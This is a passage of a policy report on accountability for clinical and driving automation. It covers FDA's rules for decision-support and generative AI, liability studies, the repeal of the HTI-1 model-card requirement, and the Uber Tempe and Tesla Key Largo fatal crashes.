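This arrangement rewards disclosure because a developer that publishes its inputs, data and validation results may avoid the cost of a submission. But FDA does not review the disclosure. The developer judges for itself whether its software meets the criteria, and the clinician reads figures the developer supplied, as Epic's customers did.

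A doctor reviewing a single recommendation can notice that a laboratory value is missing or that the patient is much older than anyone in the validation study, but cannot determine the software's error rate from one patient's record. The FDA test also assumes that clinicians who can inspect the basis of bad advice will recognise it as bad. Researchers have since tested this assumption in experiments.

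When software falls outside FDA's remit, there are few safeguards to catch errors that clinicians miss. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) states that no national policy or governance structure guides the development and adoption of AI that is not a device, including some clinical decision support. A separate federal rule on health record software did require vendors to describe their models. In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, adopted a policy that decision support should provide information doctors can "understand, evaluate, and trust". The AMA plans to work with regulators and developers on standards for evidence and validation, without which its members would have to judge each product alone.

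### What happens to the doctor in court

Criterion 4 leaves the decision, and much of the blame, with the clinician. If a patient sues, the developer of an exempt tool can argue that it designed the software for a professional who would review the advice and use their own judgement.

In US malpractice law, which is mostly state law, a patient must show that the doctor's care fell below the professional standard and caused the injury. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) conclude in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that a doctor who gives standard care is generally safe from liability, even if the software correctly recommended something else. A doctor who departs from standard care on the software's advice risks liability if the patient is harmed. On their reading, the law encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway. This limits the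 benefit to patients, because software helps most when it correctly recommends something unusual.

Jurors may look more favourably on a doctor's use of AI than the legal analysis would suggest. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommended standard or nonstandard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants then judged whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. When the system recommended standard care, they judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care brought no similar protection. Participants thus gave doctors some credit for following the software.

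A later experiment found a larger risk for doctors who overlook something the software caught. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked members of the public to judge a radiologist accused of missing a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the system had missed it too. Telling participants about the system's error rates weakened the effect.

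That last finding gives clinicians their own reason to want validation data. A jury may judge a nurse harshly for ignoring a sepsis alert, but it may be more forgiving if it learns how many such alerts were false. Criterion 4 can also work against the doctor, though. If the screen showed that a key test result was missing and the doctor followed the recommendation anyway, the patient's lawyer can use that as evidence.

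These experiments measure the reactions of people reading short stories. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together, and many claims settle before any jury hears them. The results are therefore better evidence of which facts will look bad in court than of how often doctors will lose. They also apply to software that isn't exempt, such as radiology models, which are devices, so a doctor can face this liability risk even when FDA has reviewed the product.

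AMA's *White House AI Action Plan* describes liability as a top concern that makes physicians hesitate to adopt AI, and supports limits on their liability for the software's errors. Physicians also face risks beyond malpractice. According to AMA, the final version of a federal rule against discrimination in health programmes, first proposed in 2022, required them to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. A doctor can hardly do that without information on how a model performs for different groups of patients.

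### Generative AI and a graded view of risk

Criterion 4 works best for software with a fixed list of inputs and a stable method. Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, has neither. Users can type anything, similar questions can produce different answers, and the product may change whenever a supplier updates the underlying model. On 18 August 2026, FDA asked for public comment on how to regulate such products through a 26-question discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. FDA stressed that the paper is neither draft guidance nor a change of policy.

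The paper contains a grid for assessing risk. One axis shows how independently the software acts, and the other shows how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four steps on the first axis:

- The software gives information without directing anyone to act.
- It directs the user towards an action.
- It takes an action under a professional's supervision.
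- It acts with full autonomy.

Lenz compares the grid to an established device safety standard, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. With less supervision, a wrong output is more likely to reach the patient.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, includes some of the FDA paper's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on adjusting a patient's long-acting insulin ranks high, although both only provide information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting a set of orders for clot-dissolving stroke treatment.

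FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. A conversation can also move from general information to instructions, so FDA asks how to assess whole conversations. FDA counts sending people to hospital unnecessarily as a harm, as well as clear errors such as telling a patient with a heart attack to wait.

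Under criterion 4, a clinician either can or cannot review the basis for a recommendation, whereas the grid allows for degrees of human checking, and FDA could ask for more evidence as the risk rises. The grid suits patients better than criterion 4 does, because they often can't check medical advice at all. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that software for patients may warrant tighter controls for that reason.

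The grid does not replace the four criteria. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that FDA did not say which generative functions count as devices. FDA also did not connect regions of the grid to existing device classes or to specific amounts of evidence.

For products that do count as devices, FDA is considering an evaluation modelled on the training and licensing of clinicians. The developer would first run the finished product through standard tests of skills such as recognising emergencies, staying within its intended use and expressing uncertainty, and then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice. One option is shadow deployment, in which the software runs on real patients' data but staff do not see its output, much as Mass General Brigham ran Epic's second sepsis model. Only some products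 would need a prospective clinical study.

FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this trade, arguing that a study before launch captures only one version of a product at one moment. This is a good argument for monitoring but a weaker one for reducing the tests before sale, because monitoring finds a failure only after the product has reached patients. Lenz notes that FDA has allowed similar trades for other devices in principle but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

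Many of these products will run on a general-purpose model from another company, and the device maker may know little about how that company trained it. FDA suggests that the model's developer could send FDA a confidential file on the training data, known failures and planned updates. The device maker could refer to the file without seeing it. FDA would then have information that neither the device maker nor the clinician has. However, submission would be voluntary, and FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

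### Doctors and developers answer FDA

By the autumn, the FDA had received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Provider groups asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argued that the companies that make these devices are best equipped to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026).

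Hospitals had been moving towards this position for some time. In a December 2025 letter, the American Hospital Association asked FDA for standards, aimed at vendors and developers, for measuring AI devices after deployment (AHA, 2025). MedTech Dive reported that, in response to an earlier FDA request about real-world performance, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, while device companies wanted FDA to use its existing rules rather than add new ones.

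The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, responded to the new paper in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber supports the two axes in principle, but it wants objective criteria for placing a product on them and does not want a product's position on the grid to determine its legal class automatically. It says FDA should first decide whether the software is a device at all, applying the exclusions in section 520(o). It also prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims of "competency".

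The Chamber asks FDA to consider whether a person reviews the output before clinical action is taken, and how qualified that person is. This request conflicts with what the provider groups want. A doctor's presence would lower the product's risk rating and so reduce the evidence the developer must produce. That is reasonable if the doctor can catch the errors. If not, the developer gets lighter requirements because of a check that doesn't work, and the doctor is still the one the patient sues.

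FDA can settle only part of this dispute. It can require manufacturers to test and monitor their products, but it does not regulate the practice of medicine, and courts decide who compensates an injured patient. RAPS reported that when FDA's own advisers discussed generative AI, they were divided over whether accountability belonged with FDA, the manufacturers or the health systems that deploy the devices.

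Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, companies can learn from individual decisions. Innolitics cites the December 2025 clearance of UpDoc, a product that talks with patients but follows a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision.

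## The US rule that made vendors describe their models, and its repeal

FDA's criterion 4 gives developers a reason to explain their software but does not require them to. Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required companies that sell electronic health records to describe each predictive tool they supply under 31 headings. The government has repealed that requirement, effective 28 December 2026.

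### How certification reached the vendors

The rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which is in the same government department as FDA and runs a certification programme for health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so uncertified products are hard to sell. In 2021, 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians had a certified system, according to ONC figures in the Federal Register.

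The requirement was part of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), a rule usually called HTI-1. It took effect on 11 March 2024, and vendors had to comply from 31 December, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

HTI-1 defined predictive tools broadly. The definition, quoted in Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covers any technology that derives relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation. It includes a logistic regression like Epic's sepsis score but not a drug-interaction warning based on a fixed list. Vendors did not have to offer predictive tools, but they had to describe any they offered.

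Vendors also had to analyse how those tools could be invalid, unfair or unsafe, act on what they found, and publish a summary of their risk management practices. These duties did not cover tools that a hospital built itself or bought from another company. For those, the record software only had to provide a place for the hospital to enter the same information. HIMSS, an association for health technology professionals, expected a federal task force to address third-party tools (*HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024).

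### The 31 items

ONC called the items "source attributes", and most people called the full set a model card. The table groups the attributes by what a hospital can judge from them. The example describes a hypothetical score that predicts which patients will be readmitted.

| What the hospital can judge | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the tool and what its output means | 4 | The record vendor built it with its own money. It gives the probability that a patient will return within 30 days of discharge. |
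| Whether the tool suits the planned use | 6 | It helps discharge planners decide which adults to telephone. Do not use it for maternity patients or to delay a discharge. |
| Whether the training data resemble local patients, and what the developer did about bias | 6 | The data are 300,000 stays at four urban teaching hospitals. Age and sex are inputs, but race is not. The developer compared error rates by race and type of insurance. |
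| How well it works, and who checked | 9 | The AUC was 0.74 on other stays at the same four hospitals. External validation: not available. Studies of patient outcomes: not available. |
| Whether it will keep working | 6 | The vendor checks accuracy once a year and retrains the model every two years. Accuracy on local data: not available. |

A rural hospital that reads this card learns that no one has tested the score outside the hospitals that supplied the training data. It can ask the vendor for such a test, or test the score on its own patients before showing it to staff.

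The "not available" entries in the example would have been lawful. HTI-1 set no minimum accuracy, and it let vendors say they had no information on external validation, patient outcomes or performance on local data. A card could meet the rule and still leave out the figures a hospital most needs, though the hospital would at least know they were missing.

A card would have made some failures visible. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted future costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Anyone who saw the output described as "predicted cost" could have asked whether cost was the right thing to predict. The problem with Epic's first sepsis model would have been harder to catch this way,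 because Epic could have truthfully described the output as a risk of sepsis without mentioning that it had used billing codes to identify sepsis.

### ONC's case for repeal

ONC proposed the repeal in December 2025 as part of a wider deregulatory rule, HTI-5. The motive was partly political. When ONC wrote HTI-1, it cited President Biden's executive orders on AI and racial equity, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump also ordered agencies to review anything done under the old AI order. In the Federal Register, ONC also gave reasons unrelated to the change of president.

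ONC mainly argued that the cards had shown no benefit. Vendors had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them. ONC wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a single item. It also knew of no hospital that had removed a deficient algorithm, or tested one on local data, because of the rule. In 2024 it had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models alone, but it now said the expected benefits were not appearing.

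ONC also accepted the vendors' complaint that the rule applied unevenly. A record vendor had to describe its sepsis model, while a technology company selling a similar model to the same hospital did not, and ONC had no power over that company. Finally, vendors told ONC that describing their models was a burden and held back innovation.

ONC released the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reported that ONC removed 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, after proposing to remove 34. The final rule still repealed the model card. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), vendors no longer have to display the items, manage the risks of their predictive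 tools, or keep either up to date.

The $1.55 billion in Pennic's title is the government's estimate of the savings from the whole rule, calculated as the present value of about $108 million a year forever, so we can learn little from it about what the model cards cost.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the final rule, a large majority of public comments opposed removing the cards. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but still held that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the burden discouraged investment. It added that the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

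### Did anyone read the cards?

ONC is probably right that few clinicians did. A nurse with a flagged patient has no reason to look up how the developer chose its training data. But HTI-1 was not written mainly for that nurse. *Decision support interventions* (2025), ONC's text of the requirement, describes the people who switch on predictive tools as "a limited set of identified users", and HIMSS describes a similarly limited group who could edit the items. In most hospitals these would be the staff who choose and configure software. Some of the comments that Nonalgorithmic describes also named governance, procurement and safety teams as the real readers.

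ONC's evidence about these readers was weak. It based its claim that clinicians had no time for the cards on an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, whose members were paying for the requirement. The requirement was less than four months old at the time. The lack of public evidence that anyone used the cards is also only weak evidence that nobody did, because hospitals seldom publish the minutes of the committees that buy their software. Certified software had to be able to export user feedback, such as the action a user took and the date, but none of the items HIMSS lists would show whether anyone opened a card.

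The other side had no count of how many people read the model cards either. The California Department of Justice (2026) told ONC that providers had affirmed the importance of clear information from vendors. Its best evidence came from an inquiry it opened in 2022 into hospitals' use of algorithms. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's own assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that vendors withheld important details as proprietary. Some had removed race from their data but had not checked whether this reduced bias. These responses are good evidence that hospitals needed something like a model card, but the inquiry began before the cards existed, so it can't show that hospitals used them.

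Limited evidence suggests that health systems use these model descriptions. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide to governing clinical AI, makes the 31 items a required part of a hospital's file on any new tool it reviews. It reports that several large academic medical centres adopted the model card as their standard format, but gives no figures. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems, according to California.

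Less is known about the quality of what vendors wrote. The nearest evidence is a 2022 study from before the rule, in which Lu and colleagues compared Epic's documentation for 12 of its models with published guidelines on how to report such models. A typical document covered 39% of the items that applied. It is plausible that the rule's fixed list of 31 items improved on this, but ONC repealed the list without publishing a comparison.

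California argued that if providers found the cards hard to use, ONC should have revised them. This seems right to me as a response to ONC's first reason, since a shorter card written for buyers would have addressed it.

ONC's complaint about uneven treatment is harder to dismiss, because the agency could not extend the duty to companies outside its programme. California replied that certified systems are so common that ONC's standards influence the whole industry, and that a regulator should not settle for the lowest common denominator. Repeal treats vendors equally only by entitling hospitals to less information from all of them.

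### What clinicians ask for

Interviews with clinicians help explain why a model card could be useful even if nobody on the ward reads it. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed a small group of intensive care and emergency doctors and nurses about imagined prediction tools. The clinicians wanted to see which facts about the patient had led to a prediction, so they could compare them with their own judgement. They also wanted to know how certain a prediction was and when the model performed badly. Many saw an explanation as a way to justify a decision to colleagues and patients.

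A model card covers only part of this list. Readers can learn from it that a tool performs badly for certain patients, but not what produced an individual patient's score or how certain that score is.

More recent surveys cover trust and oversight in general. CHAI collected more than 150 responses from its members in March 2025, and about 90% rated transparency in AI as important, according to California. Support was particularly high for disclosing a model's limitations and for testing it for bias in real use. CHAI promotes such disclosure, and the respondents included technology companies and academics, so the figure is weak evidence of what the average doctor thinks. In an AMA survey published in February 2025, 47% of physicians ranked more oversight as the top regulatory step for increasing their trust in AI tools.

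*HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reported that health care organisations had made a similar request, asking the government for help with evaluating AI tools and with governance. Four months later, HHS finished removing the only federal rule that gave them a standard set of facts to start from.

Together, these answers suggest that clinicians want a short explanation of each output and want someone else to vet the tool beforehand. Whoever vets it needs the information on the card.

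### What still obliges a vendor to disclose

FDA's device rules still apply, but many of the tools built into health records never go through device review, as Nonalgorithmic points out.

The federal rule against discrimination, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, requires providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision support tools use race, sex, age or disability as inputs. The model card gave them this information directly. Providers still have this duty, but vendors no longer have to supply the information.

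State law fills little of the gap. *States are writing their own playbook* (Horowitz, 2026) describes widely varying state rules on chatbot disclosures, software that writes up consultations, and mental health. These rules mostly concern what patients are told rather than what vendors tell hospitals. General consumer law does not require vendors to publish accuracy figures, but it can penalise them for misleading ones. In 2024, for example, the Texas attorney general settled with a health care AI company accused of making false claims about its products to providers.

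In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) advising hospitals to assess AI tools for risk and bias and to monitor them in use. The guidance did not bind vendors.

Contracts are the remaining way for hospitals to require this information. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase agreements and to require them again whenever the vendor updates the model. It also advises them to record how often staff override or reverse a tool's output, which a model card written before launch can't include. Its example is a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians then approved more than half of the requests the AI had not, which raised the approval rate to 84%.

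Hospitals differ in their ability to do this work. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, most of them supplied by their record vendor. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to have run these tests. A large health system can also insist on disclosure, but a small hospital that would need years to change its record system has little bargaining power.

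## Two fatal crashes of cars that a human was supposed to supervise

A hospital that doubts a vendor's figures can test the model on old records before it affects any patient, but a person supervising a car has to catch its mistakes on the road, often within seconds. In each of two US crashes, the person supervising failed to catch the mistake and a bystander died. Prosecutors charged the person in the driver's seat, but not the company, after the crash in Tempe, Arizona. A jury found both the driver and the manufacturer at fault for the crash in Key Largo, Florida.

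### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system was approaching at about 71 km/h (44 mph). Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The car hit and killed Herzberg.

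The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from data that Uber supplied. The table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Other events |
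|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects her 107 metres ahead; Vasquez has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
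| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Too late to steer around her; one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Delay ends; alert sounds |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

The system detected Herzberg in good time but did not predict that she would walk in front of the car. The software predicted an object's path from the object's past positions and a typical goal for that type of object. It normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

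Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's past positions. A single position contains no information about movement, so the prediction went back to "stationary" almost every time. When a classification lasted long enough, the software made a new prediction that Herzberg would travel along the next lane, as a car or a cyclist would. She was walking steadily across the road, and her earlier positions would have shown it.

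The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and even that might not have been enough, because Uber had not programmed it to consider crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still work out such a path by tracking someone continuously. Yet Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

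### Why the car did not brake

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required the car to decelerate at more than 7 m/s², or to increase its deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they programmed a one-second delay in which the software would check the hazard and the operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

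After the delay, the software would brake as hard as it was allowed to only if this would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually. In Tempe, the delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact.

The delay was only part of the problem, and an earlier and better prediction would have given Herzberg her best chance of survival. When the software registered the emergency, 1.2 seconds remained before impact, but under Uber's limits the brakes needed 1.4 seconds (7 ÷ 5) to reach full permitted force. Braking immediately within those limits would have slowed the car by about 13 km/h.

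The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said that the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movement. With its factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the benefit. However, when a British research centre repeated the crash on a test track, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

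### What the operator was doing

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. Video from inside the car showed her looking down towards where she had put the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes. Her final glance down began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds, so she had already looked up when the alert sounded.

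She told investigators that she had been paying attention to the car's tablet, which showed the route and let her record unusual events, and that her personal phone was in her purse. The tablet's log recorded no interaction near the time of the crash, and the streaming provider's records covered the entire trip.

The video of the road shows Herzberg only about 2 seconds before impact, which could have misled investigators in the operator's favour. But when police drove the same car slowly towards the spot four nights later, they could see an officer in dark clothes with a bicycle from 194 metres away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

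### What the board found about Uber

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, which is the tendency to watch a system less closely because it rarely fails. Making a system more reliable can therefore make people supervise it less carefully. The NTSB also listed as contributing factors Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

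Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan. Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, had two people in each car.

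Every car had a camera pointing at the driver's seat, so managers could have checked on the remaining operator. They rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, in the eleven months to February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez, who had completed the route 73 times and received a performance award a few months before the crash.

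When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put the second person back in the car and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The software now kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and Uber had removed the delay before braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time.

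### Who was charged

In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year a grand jury indicted Vasquez, the only person charged, for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, so no civil jury examined its decisions either. NTSB did examine them, and it was the forum, in Bovens's terms, that questioned Uber most thoroughly. But it could not impose consequences, because it does not assign legal blame and can only make recommendations. It asked NHTSA to make developers submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and asked Arizona to review applications before allowing tests. US law also bars the use of NTSB's reports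 as evidence in suits for damages.

### What Autopilot and the driver did in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S about 100 miles home from his office. He was on an unlit two-lane country road with Autopilot on. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on the phone to an airline, trying to book a flight. Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. Tesla's manual warned drivers to use the automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, and to pay full attention.

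The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts that both sides agreed on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62 mph (100 km/h). The car continued to steer itself. Sixty-six seconds before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator.

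McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe on the far side. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla's software had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car gave no audible warning and did not use its emergency brakes. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact and showed a visual alert. McGee had his head down and had little chance of seeing it.

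The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled automatic emergency braking. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have activated, so the plaintiffs needed a case that did not depend on the brakes alone.

### Two arguments that the design was defective

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla. In June 2025 the court allowed a jury to consider two main arguments about Autopilot's design.

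The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let drivers activate Autopilot on roads it was not meant for. Tesla's software had enough information about the road to limit the car's speed there, but it left Autopilot available.

They also argued that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. Autopilot gave inattentive drivers audible warnings. If they ignored these, they got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot. A driver could cancel the strikeout by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in his three months with the car, including one on the fatal journey, and was one warning away from another strikeout when he crashed. A plaintiffs' expert said that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculative, but the court left the question to the jury.

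McGee's testimony helped both sides. He accepted that the car was not self-driving and that spotting a stop sign was his job, but he also believed that Autopilot would stop for a parked car. He told the jury that he "trusted the technology too much", according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). The plaintiffs blamed Tesla's marketing for this kind of trust. A company video had said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". McGee may never have seen that video, though he thought he had watched others online of people driving with their hands off the wheel.

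### The crash data that Tesla said it did not have

The car had saved what Tesla calls a collision snapshot, a record of what its cameras detected before the crash. The plaintiffs needed it to prove that the software had detected the Tahoe and the couple. They didn't get it until October 2024, five and a half years after the crash.

Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers within moments of the crash and then marked its own copy for deletion, as Tesla's cars normally do. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in its central database as well.

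About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied what he could onto a thumb drive and told the investigator that the data was corrupted. The technician later said that he had never switched on the computer that held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew this statement after finding evidence that contradicted it.

The plaintiffs were preparing for trial without the snapshot when they decided to recover the computers from the Highway Patrol. They hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years extracting data from wrecked Teslas. Tesla proposed switching the computer on to see what it contained. The hacker objected because a restart could trigger an update and overwrite the data. He worked on a forensic copy instead, and within minutes he found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot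 on the night of the crash. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" and denied any intent to hide it. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that the failure was intentional, but ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data. In October 2025, she went further and sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

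Both sides used the snapshot at trial. In a video made from it, the software detects the Tahoe from about 52 metres and a pedestrian from about 35 metres, while planning a path through where the couple stood. The plaintiffs argued that the car had detected the danger and did not warn McGee. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time to react. The data is consistent with both arguments, because a record of what the software detected cannot settle what Tesla should have designed the car to do.

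Other victims may find such data harder to get. Few can pay for years of litigation, and greentheonly said Tesla had tightened its controls so much that he could not extract the same file from a new crash. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, federal investigators got a comprehensive dataset from Uber. European law will deal with the problem of access to data partly by letting courts presume a defect when a manufacturer withholds evidence.

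### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025, after less than a day of deliberation, the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed only its share. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives that share as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Fortune.

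Earlier juries had treated Tesla more favorably. One cleared the company in a trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking. The people hurt in Key Largo had not chosen to use Autopilot, so Tesla could not argue that they were responsible for their own injuries.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

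Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the foundation's lawyer argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. But the jury's percentages divide responsibility for the crash, while punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla itself behaved, and a company can behave very badly while causing a third of an accident.

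The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia made a narrower argument about a state limit on punitive damages, which is three times the compensation. If the court calculates the limit from Tesla's own $42.6 million share of the compensation, it can award at most about $128 million in punitive damages. If it uses the full $129 million, the $200 million punitive award is well within the limit.

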